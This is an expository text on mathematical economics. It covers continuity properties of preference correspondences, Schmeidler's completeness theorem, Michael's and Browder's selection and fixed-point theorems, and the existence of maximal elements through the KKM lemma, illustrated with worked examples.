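The existence proofs usually replace P(x) by its convex hull and, in an abstract economy, intersect it with the set of permitted strategies. These operations must preserve the continuity required for the next step.

Taking convex hulls preserves lower semicontinuity. Suppose y is a weighted average of points y_1, …, y_k in P(x). For every x′ near x, P(x′) contains points close to each of y_1, …, y_k. Their average with the same weights lies in co P(x′) and is close to y. Yannelis and Prabhakar take this fact from a 1956 paper by Ernest Michael, and they prove that taking convex hulls also preserves open lower sections. In that case, y_1, …, y_k all remain in P(x′) for x′ near x, so y remains in co P(x′).

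Taking closures preserves lower semicontinuity too, since an open set meets the closure of P(x) exactly when it meets P(x), but it may not preserve open lower sections. If P(x) = (x, 1] on [0, 1], for example, the closure of P(x) is [x, 1] for x < 1. For y strictly between 0 and 1, the points x for which this closure contains y form [0, y], which is not open.

The intersection of two lower semicontinuous correspondences need not be lower semicontinuous. On the interval from −1 to 1, let F(x) = {x} and G(x) = {−x}. Each is lower semicontinuous because its value is a single point that varies continuously with x. Their intersection is {0} at x = 0 and empty everywhere else. It is not lower semicontinuous, because a lower semicontinuous correspondence on an interval cannot be non-empty at only one point.

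The intersection of two lower semicontinuous correspondences is lower semicontinuous if one of them has an open graph. Suppose F is lower semicontinuous, G has an open graph, and y lies in both F(x) and G(x). For x′ near x, G(x′) contains every point close enough to y. Because F is lower semicontinuous, F(x′) contains a point that close to y, and this point lies in both sets.

Lechicki and Spakowski (1985), in *A note on intersection of lower semicontinuous multifunctions*, give another sufficient condition. If both correspondences have closed convex values and are lower semicontinuous at x, their intersection is also lower semicontinuous at x, provided that its value at x is bounded and has nonempty interior. The example with {x} and {−x} fails this condition because the intersection at 0 is a single point, which has empty interior.

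Intersections preserve open lower sections without any such conditions, because the set of points where y lies in both sets is the intersection of two open sets. Yannelis and Prabhakar use this in their theorem for abstract economies, where they assume open lower sections for both the preferences and the sets of permitted strategies. Lower semicontinuity is enough for their theorem on maximal elements in Euclidean space, which uses Michael's theorem on continuous selections and needs the convex hull but no intersection.

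### When continuity forces an ordering

All three conditions concern strict preference only. If one also asks for continuity of the weak preference ≽, "at least as good as", incompleteness may become impossible. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, discovered this in a note of two pages. Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, restate the theorem with these hypotheses:

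- The set X of options is connected.
- ≽ is transitive, and x ≽ x for every x.
- For every x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do the options that x is at least as good as.
- For every x, the options strictly better than x form an open set, and so do the options strictly worse than x.
- There is at least one pair with x ≻ y.

Then ≽ is complete.

The proof uses connectedness twice. Suppose x ≻ y. The set of options z with z ≻ y or x ≻ z is open. Replacing ≻ by ≽ does not enlarge this set, because if z ≽ y but not z ≻ y, then y ≽ z, and transitivity gives x ≻ z. The case x ≽ z is similar. So the set is also closed. It contains x, and X is connected, so it is all of X. Every option is therefore better than y or worse than x.

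Now suppose that the person cannot compare v and w. By the first step, v is better than y or worse than x. We can assume v ≻ y, because the other case is symmetric. Applying the first step to v ≻ y, w is better than y or worse than v. The person cannot compare w with v, so w ≻ y. Therefore y is worse than both v and w.

These options form an open set. Replacing ≻ by ≽ again gives the same set. If v ≽ z and w ≽ z, then z ≽ v is impossible, because it would give w ≽ v, and z ≽ w is impossible for the same reason. So the set is also closed, and it is all of X. But then v would be worse than itself, a contradiction.

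Suppose the player with two criteria, for whom A, B and C are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), considers one strategy at least as good as another when it is worth at least as much on both criteria. This relation is transitive and has the closed sets that Schmeidler's theorem requires, but it is incomplete, so by the theorem some set of strictly better or strictly worse strategies is not open. The set of strategies strictly worse than C is an example. It contains the mixture of two-thirds A and one-third B, which is worth (2, 1). With slightly more weight on A, the mixture is worth (2.01, 0.99), and the player can't compare it with C.

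If strict preference instead means a higher value on both criteria, the strict sets are open. But a transitive weak preference with this strict part, such as "higher on both or equal on both", has sets that are not closed.

Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, call a preference fragile if it contains a strict comparison with incomparable pairs arbitrarily close to it. The comparison between C and the mixture worth (2, 1) is an example. Khan and Uyanık show that a well-known theory of incomplete preferences over lotteries, which represents a preference by a set of utility functions that must all agree, involves fragile preferences.

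Khan and Uyanık also weaken Schmeidler's transitivity assumption. They require only that indifference is transitive and that strict preference carries over to indifferent alternatives, so that x ≻ y and y ∼ z give x ≻ z, and x ∼ y and y ≻ z give x ≻ z. Under the remaining hypotheses, the preference is then both complete and fully transitive. They also prove a converse, that whenever X is disconnected, some continuous and transitive preference on X with at least one strict comparison is incomplete. For instance, if X consists of the two intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3], a person may prefer larger numbers within each interval but not compare numbers from different intervals. Sets of mixed strategies in a finite game are convex and hence connected, so no such preference exists on them.

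Requiring continuity only along the line segments between lotteries does not help much either. In *Completeness and transitivity of preferences on mixture sets*, Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2019) similarly show that two continuity conditions of this kind together rule out transitive but incomplete preferences.

In earlier work that also bears on cyclic preferences, Khan and Uyanık study Shafer's non-transitive consumer, whose preference is complete, continuous and strictly convex. They split transitivity into four parts (strict preference alone, indifference alone, and the two mixed cases) and show that a preference with these three properties satisfies either all four parts or none.

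These results do not apply to the theorems of Mas-Colell and of Shafer and Sonnenschein, because those theorems begin with a strict preference and assume neither transitivity nor closed sets for a weak preference. Khan and Uyanık say that their theorems have no implications for this work. Treating every absence of strict preference as indifference would give a complete weak preference, with closed sets if the strict sections are open. But that weak preference need not be transitive, as with the two criteria.

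Schmeidler had avoided the problem in a 1969 existence theorem, two years before he proved the general result. The traders in that theorem have strict preferences that are transitive, have open sections and always favour more goods, but need not be complete. As *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) points out, full continuity would have made the theorem a corollary of an earlier one by Robert Aumann. An existence theorem described as "without completeness" may therefore still assume completeness indirectly, through its continuity hypotheses.

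### From lotteries to strategies

In a finite game, it is natural to derive each player's better replies from their preferences over lotteries. Let R(m) be the set of lotteries that player i prefers to the lottery m. Then y_i is in P_i(x), the set of player i's better replies to x, when the lottery produced by (y_i, x_{−i}) is in R(m), where m is the lottery produced by x.

Convexity carries over because, with the other players' strategies fixed, the lottery is linear in player i's own probabilities. If x_i were a weighted average of better replies, the lottery produced by x would be the same average of lotteries in R, and it would lie in the convex hull of the lotteries preferred to it, which convexity rules out. But lower semicontinuity can be lost, as in a game where two players have two strategies each.

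Player 1 plays T with probability p and B otherwise. Player 2 plays L with probability q and R otherwise. Write (p, q) for the lottery that these independent choices produce over the four outcomes TL, TR, BL and BR. A general lottery m over the outcomes need not come from independent choices, but it still has a total probability p of T and a total probability q of L. Define player 1's preference as follows:

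- If q < 1, R(m) is the convex hull of the sure outcome TL and all lotteries (p′, q) with p′ < p.
- If q = 1 and p < 1, R(m) contains only TL.
- R(TL) is empty.

Every R(m) is convex by definition, and m never belongs to R(m). Suppose first that q < 1. If a lottery in R(m) is a mixture with TL as one of its components, it gives L a total probability above q, so it is not m. If TL is not a component, the lottery is some (p′, q) with p′ < p, which gives T a lower probability than m does. If q = 1 and p < 1, the only preferred lottery is TL, which differs from m.

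R is also lower semicontinuous. TL belongs to R(m) for every m other than TL, so it remains preferred after any small change in m. The only other preferred lotteries arise when q < 1, and have the form tTL + (1 − t)(p′, q), with t between 0 and 1 and p′ < p. If m changes slightly, so that its totals become p* and q*, then q* is still below 1 and p* is still above p′, so the lottery tTL + (1 − t)(p′, q*) is preferred to the new m. This lottery is close to the original preferred lottery, tTL + (1 − t)(p′, q).

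Player 1 controls only p, so she cannot reach all of these lotteries. When q < 1, the reachable lotteries (p′, q) in R are those with p′ < p, since any weight on TL would raise the probability of L. So P_1(p, q) = [0, p). When q = 1, playing T for sure produces TL, so P_1(p, 1) = {1} for p < 1.

This P_1 is not lower semicontinuous. At (0.5, 1), player 1's only better reply is to play T for sure. At (0.5, 0.99), the better replies are the probabilities below 0.5, none of which is close to 1. Player 1 still prefers the outcome TL there, but can reach it only if player 2 also changes strategy. Playing T for sure gives TL with probability 0.99 and TR with probability 0.01, and player 1 does not prefer this lottery to the current one.

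Suppose player 2 maximises expected utility and prefers L against B and R against T. If q < 1, player 1 is content only at p = 0, so player 2 faces B and wants q = 1. If q = 1, player 1 is content only at p = 1, so player 2 faces T and wants q = 0. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

Cycles are not the cause, because Player 1's preference over lotteries is acyclic. While q is below 1, every step to a preferred lottery either raises the probability of L or keeps it the same and lowers the probability of T. Once q reaches 1, the only possible step is to TL, which is a maximal element.

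Open lower sections over lotteries would not guarantee lower semicontinuity of P_1 either. Suppose player 1 prefers TL to every other lottery and has no other preferences. Then R has open lower sections, because the lotteries other than TL form an open set. But player 1 has a better reply only when q = 1 and p < 1, and these profiles do not form an open set, so P_1 is not lower semicontinuous. With the same player 2, this game does have equilibria, for example at p = 1/2 and q = 0. Lower semicontinuity can fail because open lower sections only ensure that a fixed lottery stays preferred after a small change in the current one, and a change in q also changes the lottery that a given strategy of player 1 produces.

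An open graph does carry over from preferences over lotteries to P_i. The lotteries produced by x and by (y_i, x_{−i}) both depend continuously on x and y_i. So if y_i belongs to P_i(x) and the graph over lotteries is open, the second lottery remains preferred to the first after any small enough change in x and y_i. Since P_i has an open graph, it is also lower semicontinuous.

An open graph would rule out player 1's preferences in the game. Player 1 prefers TL to (0.5, 1), so with an open graph player 1 would also prefer (1, q) to (0.5, q) for q close enough to 1. But player 1 also prefers (0, q) to (0.5, q). The equal mixture of (1, q) and (0, q) is (0.5, q), so with convex preferences player 1 would have to prefer (0.5, q) to itself.

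## Continuous selections and the fixed points they give

A selection of a correspondence P is a function f that picks one point f(x) from each non-empty set P(x). If X is compact and convex and P(x) is a non-empty subset of X for every x in X, then any continuous selection of P has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and this is also a fixed point of P. Finding a continuous selection takes some care, because choosing f(x) separately at each x usually gives a discontinuous function.

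### Averaging a finite number of picks

If X is a compact subset of Euclidean space and P has non-empty convex values and open lower sections, then P has a continuous selection. The proof constructs the selection as an average of finitely many points, with weights that depend on x.

1. *Cover X.* For each y, let U_y be the lower section of y, the set of points x with y in P(x). Each U_y is open. Every x lies in at least one of them because P(x) is non-empty.
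2. *Keep finitely many.* Since X is compact, finitely many of these open sets already cover it. Call them U_1, …, U_k and the corresponding points y_1, …, y_k.
3. *Choose weights.* Let d_i(x) be the distance from x to the part of X outside U_i, or 1 if U_i is all of X. This function is continuous, positive on U_i and zero elsewhere. Divide by the total to get g_i(x) = d_i(x) / (d_1(x) + … + d_k(x)). The total is never zero, because every x lies in some U_i. The functions g_i are continuous and non-negative and add up to 1 at every x. Mathematicians call such a family a partition of unity.
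4. *Average.* Let f(x) = g_1(x)y_1 + … + g_k(x)y_k. This function is continuous. The point y_i has positive weight only when x is in U_i, which means that y_i is in P(x). So f(x) is a weighted average of points of P(x), and it lies in P(x) because P(x) is convex.

The function f does not jump when y_i drops out of P(x), because the weight on y_i has already fallen to zero by then.

For an example on [0, 1], let P(x) contain the points less than 0.3 away from 1 − x, so that P(0) = (0.7, 1] and P(0.5) = (0.2, 0.8). A point y belongs to P(x) exactly when x is less than 0.3 away from 1 − y, so the lower sections are open. Three values of y are enough:

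- 0.8 belongs to P(x) for x in [0, 0.5).
- 0.5 belongs to P(x) for x in (0.2, 0.8).
- 0.2 belongs to P(x) for x in (0.5, 1].

These intervals cover [0, 1]. Without the middle one, the other two would miss only x = 0.5. The distances in step 3 are 0.5 − x on the first interval, the smaller of x − 0.2 and 0.8 − x on the second, and x − 0.5 on the third. Dividing each distance by the total of all three gives the following weights.

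| x | Weight on 0.8 | Weight on 0.5 | Weight on 0.2 | f(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | (0.5 − x)/0.3 | (x − 0.2)/0.3 | 0 | 1 − x |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 | (0.8 − x)/0.3 | (x − 0.5)/0.3 | 1 − x |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

At x = 0.3, for example, the weights are 2/3 on 0.8 and 1/3 on 0.5, so f(0.3) = 0.7. The only fixed point of f is 0.5, which lies in P(0.5) = (0.2, 0.8). Every number strictly between 0.35 and 0.65 is also a fixed point of P. Other values of y or other weights would lead to different fixed points of f.

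Step 4 can fail if the values of P are not convex. Let P(x) contain every number in [0, 1] except x. The lower sections are open, and the points 0 and 1 suffice for the construction, since 0 belongs to P(x) for x > 0 and 1 belongs to P(x) for x < 1. With weights x on 0 and 1 − x on 1, we get f(x) = 1 − x. Then f(1/2) = 1/2, which is not in P(1/2), so f is not a selection from P. In fact, P has no continuous selection, because any such selection would have a fixed point, and x never belongs to P(x).

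### Browder's fixed-point theorem

Browder (1968), in *The Fixed Point Theory of Multi-valued Mappings in Topological Vector Spaces*, proved the corresponding fixed-point theorem. If X is a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a Hausdorff linear topological space, and P is a correspondence from X to X with non-empty convex values and open lower sections, then P has a fixed point. A Hausdorff linear topological space is a vector space, possibly infinite-dimensional, where addition and scaling are continuous and any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.

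Yannelis and Prabhakar found the same theorem independently, and their proof works for X of any dimension. Every value of f is an average of y_1, …, y_k, so f maps the convex hull of these points into itself. The hull has finite dimension even if X does not, so Brouwer's theorem applies to f on the hull. In the example, the hull is the interval [0.2, 0.8].

Yannelis and Prabhakar also proved the selection theorem for paracompact domains, which need not be compact. This matters for games because the profiles at which a player has a better reply form an open set, which is usually not compact, so an open cover of it may have no finite subcover. In a paracompact domain, we can refine any open cover so that each point has a neighbourhood that meets only finitely many of the sets. The sum that defines f then has finitely many nonzero terms near each point, so f is still continuous. Every subset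 of Euclidean space is paracompact. Saveliev, in *Fixed points and selections of set-valued maps on spaces with convexity*, credits this selection theorem to Browder as well.

### Michael's theorem

Some very simple correspondences do not have open lower sections. If P(x) = {1 − x} on [0, 1], each lower section is a single point, which is not open. More generally, a continuous function on X, treated as a single-valued correspondence, has open lower sections only if it is constant. This is because its lower sections are disjoint and cover X, and a convex set cannot be split into two or more non-empty open pieces. A single-valued correspondence is lower semicontinuous exactly when the function is continuous, so a theorem for lower semicontinuous correspondences would cover all these cases.

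Ernest Michael proved one in 1956. Castellani, Giuli and Pappalardo (2017), in *A Ky Fan minimax inequality for quasiequilibria on finite dimensional spaces*, state it in the form that games need:

*Let X be a metric space, and let P be a lower semicontinuous correspondence from X to n-dimensional Euclidean space with non-empty convex values. Then P has a continuous selection.*

A metric space is a set with a distance between its points, so X can be any subset of Euclidean space.

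This is part of Michael's Theorem 3.1'''. *Ernest Michael and theory of continuous selections* (Repovš and Semenov, 2008) explains that Michael began with two known theorems on extending ordinary functions, numbered 3.1 and 3.2, and used primes for their counterparts about correspondences. The best known of these, Theorem 3.2'', allows any paracompact domain and values in any Banach space (a complete normed space, possibly infinite-dimensional), but requires the values to be closed. Theorem 3.1''' does not require closed values if they are finite-dimensional. This is a great advantage for preferences, because sets of better options such as (x, 1] are usually not closed.

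The proof first constructs a continuous function whose values lie in the closure of P(x), then moves those values into P(x).

For ε > 0, let P^ε(x) be the set of points less than ε away from P(x). A point y belongs to P^ε(x) exactly when P(x) meets the open ball of radius ε around y. Since P is lower semicontinuous, the points x where this happens form an open set, so P^ε has open lower sections. Its values are also convex, so the averaging construction gives a continuous function whose value at each x is less than ε away from P(x). The worked example was a case of this, with P(x) = {1 − x} and ε = 0.3.

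We can improve the approximation step by step. Let f_1 be a continuous function less than 1/2 away from P(x) at every x, and let P_1(x) be the part of P(x) less than 1/2 away from f_1(x). P_1(x) is non-empty and convex, and P_1 is lower semicontinuous because it is the intersection of P with a correspondence that has an open graph. So there is a continuous function f_2 less than 1/4 away from P_1(x) at every x, and hence less than 1/4 away from P(x) and less than 3/4 away from f_1(x).

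Continuing in this way, we get functions f_n such that f_n(x) is less than 1/2^n away from P(x). Successive functions differ by less than 3/4, 3/8, 3/16 and so on. These bounds have a finite sum, so the functions converge uniformly to a continuous function f, and f(x) lies in the closure of P(x). *Michael's selection theorem and applications to the Maréchal topology* (2024) uses the same kind of limit to prove the version for closed values.

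If P(x) is closed, the proof is complete. Otherwise the limit can be a boundary point outside P(x). For example, if P(x) = (0, 1) for every x, the constant functions 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … are all selections, but they converge to 0, which is not in P(x). *Continuous selections of multivalued mappings* (Repovš and Semenov, 2014) describes this difficulty as typical.

Michael's solution was to average many continuous selections of cl P, where cl P(x) is the closure of P(x), so that the result lies well inside cl P(x), away from its boundary. By the first part, cl P has a continuous selection. We can also choose one whose values lie near a given open ball V at points x where P(x) meets V. These points form an open set U. Let C be a closed subset of U. For x in C, we replace cl P(x) by the closure of the part of P(x) in V, and we leave the other values unchanged. The new correspondence is still lower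 semicontinuous with non-empty closed convex values, so it has a continuous selection, which stays in the closure of V on C.

Countably many balls V are enough to get close to every point of Euclidean space, and in a metric space countably many closed sets C fill up each U. We therefore obtain a sequence of continuous selections f_1, f_2, … of cl P whose values at each x come arbitrarily close to every point of P(x). Now let

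f(x) = (1/2)f_1(x) + (1/4)f_2(x) + (1/8)f_3(x) + …

If all the values of P lie in one bounded set, as they do for strategies, the series converges uniformly and f is continuous. (In general, Michael first pulls distant points towards f_1(x).)

It remains to show that f(x) is in P(x). Bhowmik and Yannelis (2025), in *Carathéodory-Type Selection and Random Fixed Point Theorems for Discontinuous Correspondences*, restate the two lemmas that Michael used, both about the supporting sets of a closed convex set K. A supporting set is a closed convex proper subset S of K such that whenever S contains a point strictly inside a segment in K, it contains the whole segment. The non-empty supporting sets of a triangle are its corners and edges.

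Fix x, and let K = cl P(x), z = f(x) and y_i = f_i(x). Then z lies in no supporting set of K. Suppose a supporting set S contained z. For each i, z is an average of y_i, with positive weight, and a point of K that averages all the others, so S would contain every y_i. Since the points y_i are dense in K and S is closed, S would be all of K, but a supporting set is by definition a proper subset of K.

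Only the last step needs finite dimension. In a finite-dimensional space, a point of K that lies in no supporting set is in the interior of K relative to the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that K spans. We can therefore enclose z in a small simplex whose corners belong to K. Because K is the closure of P(x), we can move each corner slightly to a point of P(x), and because there are only finitely many corners, we can do so while keeping z inside. So z is a weighted average of points of P(x), and it lies in P(x) by convexity. (If K is a single point, there is nothing to prove.)

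In infinite dimensions, no finite set of corners has z in the interior of its convex hull, and some lower semicontinuous correspondences on [0, 1] have convex values but no continuous selection.

### Selections through a chosen point

A lower semicontinuous correspondence P with convex values in Euclidean space has more than one continuous selection, unless every value is a single point. For any x_0 and any y_0 in P(x_0), some continuous selection f satisfies f(x_0) = y_0. If we replace P(x_0) by {y_0} and leave the other values unchanged, the correspondence is still lower semicontinuous, because P(x) contains points close to y_0 for all x near x_0. Michael's theorem then gives a continuous selection, which must equal y_0 at x_0. The 2008 survey by Repovš and Semenov describes this construction for any finite number of points.

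Conversely, suppose P has a continuous selection through every such pair (x_0, y_0). If P(x_0) meets an open set V at y_0, the selection through (x_0, y_0) stays in V for x near x_0, so P(x) also meets V for those x. Thus P is lower semicontinuous. So when P has convex values in Euclidean space, it is lower semicontinuous if and only if there is a continuous selection through every point of every P(x). A continuous selection can exist even if P is not lower semicontinuous, and one is enough to apply Brouwer's theorem.

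### The fixed-point theorem for lower semicontinuous correspondences

Combining Michael's theorem with Brouwer's gives the following result:

*Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space, and let P be a lower semicontinuous correspondence from X to X with non-empty convex values. Then P has a fixed point.*

Michael's theorem gives a continuous selection f of P from X to X. Brouwer's theorem gives a point x with f(x) = x, so x lies in P(x). This result is Theorem 3.4 in Yannelis and Prabhakar, who say it is implicit in Gale and Mas-Colell's 1975 paper.

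Let P(x) = [1 − x, 1] on [0, 1]. A number y belongs to P(x) when x ≥ 1 − y, so the lower section of y is [1 − y, 1]. This is not open in [0, 1] for any y below 1, so Browder's theorem does not apply. But P is lower semicontinuous, because both endpoints of the interval are continuous in x. Two continuous selections are f(x) = 1 − x, with fixed point 1/2, and g(x) = 1 − x/2, with fixed point 2/3. The fixed points of P are all the numbers from 1/2 to 1.

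Michael's theorem is not really necessary for this correspondence, since 1 belongs to every P(x) and the constant function 1 is a selection. Castellani and colleagues give an example on [0, 3] that does not allow this shortcut:

- P(x) = {1} for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.
- P(x) = (1, 2) for 1 < x < 2.
- P(x) = {2} for 2 ≤ x ≤ 3.

The averaging construction doesn't work around x = 1 because no single number belongs to P(x) for all x near 1. P(x) contains only 1 up to x = 1 and excludes 1 immediately afterwards. But P is lower semicontinuous, since the interval (1, 2) contains numbers as close to 1 or 2 as we like. One continuous selection f equals 1 up to x = 1, x from 1 to 2, and 2 after that. Its fixed points are the numbers from 1 to 2, the same as those of P.

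### Comparison with Kakutani's and Browder's theorems

In Euclidean space, the theorem for lower semicontinuous correspondences includes Browder's, because open lower sections imply lower semicontinuity. Kakutani's theorem also requires non-empty convex values, but it assumes a closed graph instead of lower semicontinuity. The table shows which theorems apply to each of four correspondences.

| Correspondence | Kakutani | Browder | Lower semicontinuous |
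| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points less than 0.3 from 1 − x | no | yes | yes |
| [1 − x, 1] | yes | no | yes |
| {1}, then (1, 2), then {2} | no | no | yes |
| Best replies in matching pennies | yes | no | no |

Castellani and colleagues give a second example, a correspondence on [0, 3] for which P(x) is {1} when x < 1, [1, 2] when 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, and {2} when x > 2. Its graph is closed, so Kakutani's theorem applies. It is not lower semicontinuous, because 1.5 belongs to P(1) but P(x) contains only 1 for x just below 1. Even so, it has the same continuous selection as the first example, so Brouwer's theorem also gives a fixed point.

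Matching pennies shows a sharper difference between the two approaches. Row's best reply switches from p = 0 to p = 1 at q = 1/2, so Row's best-reply correspondence has no continuous selection, whatever value is chosen at q = 1/2. The correspondence on the square that combines Row's and Column's best replies therefore has none either, but Kakutani's theorem still guarantees it a fixed point, which is p = q = 1/2. So neither theorem is a special case of the other, although Saveliev derives both Kakutani's and Browder's from a common theorem that uses a more general notion of convexity.

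Kakutani's theorem also relies on continuous functions, but they approximate the correspondence in a weaker sense. Arrigo Cellina proved that an upper semicontinuous correspondence with non-empty convex values can be approximated by continuous functions whose graphs lie as close as we like to its own (the theorem is included in Repovš and Semenov's *Continuous Selections of Multivalued Mappings*, 1998). For Row, such a function can stay at 0 until q = 0.49, rise in a straight line to 1 at q = 0.51, and stay there. Every point on its graph is within 0.01 of a point on the graph of the best-reply correspondence. At q = 0.505, however, the function equals 0.75, while Row's only best reply is 1. The value of each of Michael's approximations at x is close to P(x) itself, so their limit can be a selection.

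Row's better replies have a continuous selection, even though the best replies do not. When q is above 1/2 and p is below 1, let Row move halfway from p to 1, to (1 + p)/2. When q is below 1/2 and p is above 0, let Row move halfway from p to 0, to p/2. The two formulas disagree at q = 1/2, but the selection does not have to be defined there because Row has no better reply.

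## Maximal elements for a single decision-maker

In a game with one player, a Nash equilibrium is a maximal element, an option x for which P(x) is empty. The fixed-point theorem for lower semicontinuous correspondences lets us prove that one exists even if the player does not rank the options:

*Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space, and let P be a lower semicontinuous correspondence from X to X such that x never lies in co P(x). Then P(x) is empty for some x in X.*

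Suppose, for contradiction, that P(x) is non-empty for every x in X. Then co P has non-empty convex values, and it is lower semicontinuous because taking convex hulls preserves lower semicontinuity. By the fixed-point theorem, some x lies in co P(x), which contradicts the assumption that no x does.

Yannelis and Prabhakar give this proof. P(x) itself need not be convex, open or closed. The maximal elements also form a compact set, since the points with non-empty P(x) form an open set.

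### Testing the assumptions on an interval

When X = [0, 1], a direct proof shows what each assumption does. Let U be the set of numbers x in X such that the person prefers some larger number in X to x, and let D be the set of x such that they prefer some smaller number in X to x.

- U and D are open. If the person prefers y to x and y is above x, then at every x′ near x they prefer some number close to y, which is still above x′. The argument for D is the same.
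- U and D do not overlap. A number x in both would lie between two better ones, and therefore in co P(x).
- 0 is not in D and 1 is not in U, because X contains nothing below 0 or above 1.

If there were no maximal element, U and D would cover [0, 1], with 0 in U and 1 in D. But an interval is connected, so two disjoint, non-empty open sets cannot cover it.

Without convexity, a maximal element may not exist. Suppose the person prefers y to x whenever the two numbers in [0, 1] differ by more than 1/4. Every x is at least 1/2 away from 0 or from 1, so nothing is maximal. The preference has an open graph, but it is not convex. The sets U = [0, 3/4) and D = (1/4, 1] overlap, and every x in both has better options on either side. At x = 1/2, for example, the better options are the numbers below 1/4 and those above 3/4, and their convex hull is [0, 1], which includes 1/2.

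This person prefers 0 to 1 and also 1 to 0, which cannot happen when a strict preference comes from a relation "at least as good as". But a maximal element can fail to exist even without such a pair. Suppose instead that the person prefers y to x if y is above x by more than 0.2 and less than 0.6, or below x by more than 0.6. The graph is still open, and the person never prefers each of two numbers to the other. Every x below 0.8 has a better number above it, and every x above 0.6 has a better number below it, so again nothing is maximal.

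To see that continuity is needed, let P(x) = (x, 1] for x < 1 and P(1) = {0}. This is the example from HET Website, except that the person now also prefers 1 to 0. Every P(x) is convex and does not contain x, yet no point is maximal. Here U = [0, 1) and D = {1}, and D is not open. A continuous selection f would have f(x) > x for every x < 1, so f(1) = 1 by continuity, but P(1) contains only 0.

A preference may also have no maximal element if X is not compact. For example, a person who prefers larger numbers has none on [0, 1). Yannelis (1985), in *Maximal Elements over Non-Compact Subsets of Linear Topological Spaces*, uses a two-point example to show that X must also be convex. If X contains only a and b, and the person prefers each to the other, then P has convex values and open lower sections but no maximal element. Ben's three flats, placed at the corners of a triangle, are another example,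 but he never prefers two flats to each other.

Yannelis used the two-point example to correct a published claim and proved a version for sets that are closed and convex but not necessarily compact. The theorem requires that P have open lower sections and that, for some option y₀, the set of points x with y₀ outside co P(x) be compact. For instance, if a person choosing from [0, ∞) prefers numbers closer to 3, we can take y₀ = 3, since they prefer 3 to every other number. If they prefer larger numbers, the set of points x for which they do not prefer y₀ to x is [y₀, ∞), which is not compact for any y₀.

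### From Fan to Yannelis and Prabhakar

The theorem goes back to a lemma about sets with convex sections that Fan (1961) proved in *A generalization of Tychonoff's fixed point theorem*. Border's *Fixed point theory* restates the lemma for preferences, assuming that P has an open graph, that every P(x) is convex, and that x never lies in P(x).

In 1971 Sonnenschein replaced the two conditions on P(x) with the single condition that x never lies in the convex hull of P(x), and he weakened the continuity assumption. Border's version of the weaker assumption requires that, whenever P(x) is non-empty, some option is better than x and every point near x. Other options in P(x) may stop being preferred as soon as x changes.

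The version for lower semicontinuous preferences came next. Carbone (*Some Results on Maximal Elements*, 2000) credits it to Theodore Bergstrom's 1975 lecture notes, *The Existence of Maximal Elements and Equilibria in the Absence of Transitivity*, which used a selection theorem and a fixed-point theorem. Bergstrom also constructed a preference whose maximal element must be a competitive equilibrium of a market. Journal referees were not impressed, and Bergstrom left the work in his desk for 15 years, as he recounts in a later version, *When Non-transitive Relations Take Maxima and Competitive Equilibria Can't Be Beat*.

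In 1983 Yannelis and Prabhakar published two theorems on the existence of maximal elements. The first covers lower semicontinuous preferences in Euclidean space. The second applies in any Hausdorff linear topological space, assumes that preferences have open lower sections, and is proved using Browder's theorem.

With Sonnenschein's condition as Border and Carbone state it, neither his theorem nor Yannelis and Prabhakar's Euclidean theorem includes the other, although Yannelis and Prabhakar describe theirs as a slight generalisation of his. Suppose a person on [0, 1] always wants to move exactly halfway from x to 1. This preference is lower semicontinuous, but Sonnenschein's condition fails because no option is better than all the points near a given x. Now suppose a person's only preferences are for 1 over every other number and for 3/4 over 1/2. Sonnenschein's condition holds because, for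 every x < 1, 1 is better than all the points near x. But lower semicontinuity fails at 1/2 because nothing close to 3/4 is better than the other numbers near 1/2.

The proof requires a continuous selection from co P whenever P has no empty values. Sonnenschein's condition also provides one, because the averaging construction still works if we cover X with the interiors of the lower sections instead of the lower sections themselves.

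### The Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma

Fan and Sonnenschein based their proofs on the KKM lemma rather than on selections. Bronisław Knaster, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz published this lemma about closed sets in 1929. Suppose each corner of a triangle has a closed set containing it, the sets of any two corners together cover the edge between them, and all three sets together cover the triangle. Then the three sets have a point in common. The same holds for a simplex of any dimension. On an interval, the lemma is the fact that two closed sets must meet if they cover the interval and each contains a different end.

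Fan extended the lemma to infinitely many sets. In the version we need, X is a compact convex set and each y in X has a closed set F(y). If, for every finite list y_1, …, y_k in X, the sets F(y_1), …, F(y_k) together cover the convex hull of the list, then some point lies in every F(y).

To apply this to a preference with open lower sections, let F(y) be the set of all x to which the person does not prefer y. A point is maximal exactly when it lies in every F(y). Each F(y) is closed because its complement is an open lower section. If the covering condition failed, some x in the convex hull of y_1, …, y_k would lie in none of the sets F(y_i). The person would then prefer every y_i to x, so x would lie in co P(x), which we have ruled out. Fan's lemma therefore gives a maximal element.

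For a person who prefers larger numbers on [0, 1], F(y) = [y, 1], and the only common point is 1. In the two counterexamples, one can see which hypothesis of the lemma fails:

- If the person prefers numbers more than 1/4 away, F(0) = [0, 1/4] and F(1) = [3/4, 1]. Both are closed, but they do not cover the interval between 0 and 1.
- If P(1) = {0} and P(x) = (x, 1] otherwise, the covering condition holds, but F(0) = [0, 1), which is not closed.

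This route does not directly cover all lower semicontinuous preferences, because F(y) is closed only if the lower section of y is open.

Yannelis proved a slight extension of Browder's theorem from Fan's lemma and considered this proof simpler than the one that uses averaging weights. Cornet, Guo and Yannelis note that Browder's theorem also implies Fan's lemma. They restate Browder's theorem as a result about maximal elements: if a correspondence has convex values and open lower sections but no fixed point, then at least one of its values is empty.

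The KKM lemma follows from Emanuel Sperner's lemma about labels. We cut the triangle into small triangles and label each of their corners with the number (0, 1 or 2) of a set that contains it. If a corner lies on an edge of the large triangle, we use only the labels of that edge's two ends, which the covering condition allows. Sperner's lemma guarantees a small triangle with all three labels. As the cuts become finer, a subsequence of these triangles shrinks to a point, which lies in all three sets because they are closed.

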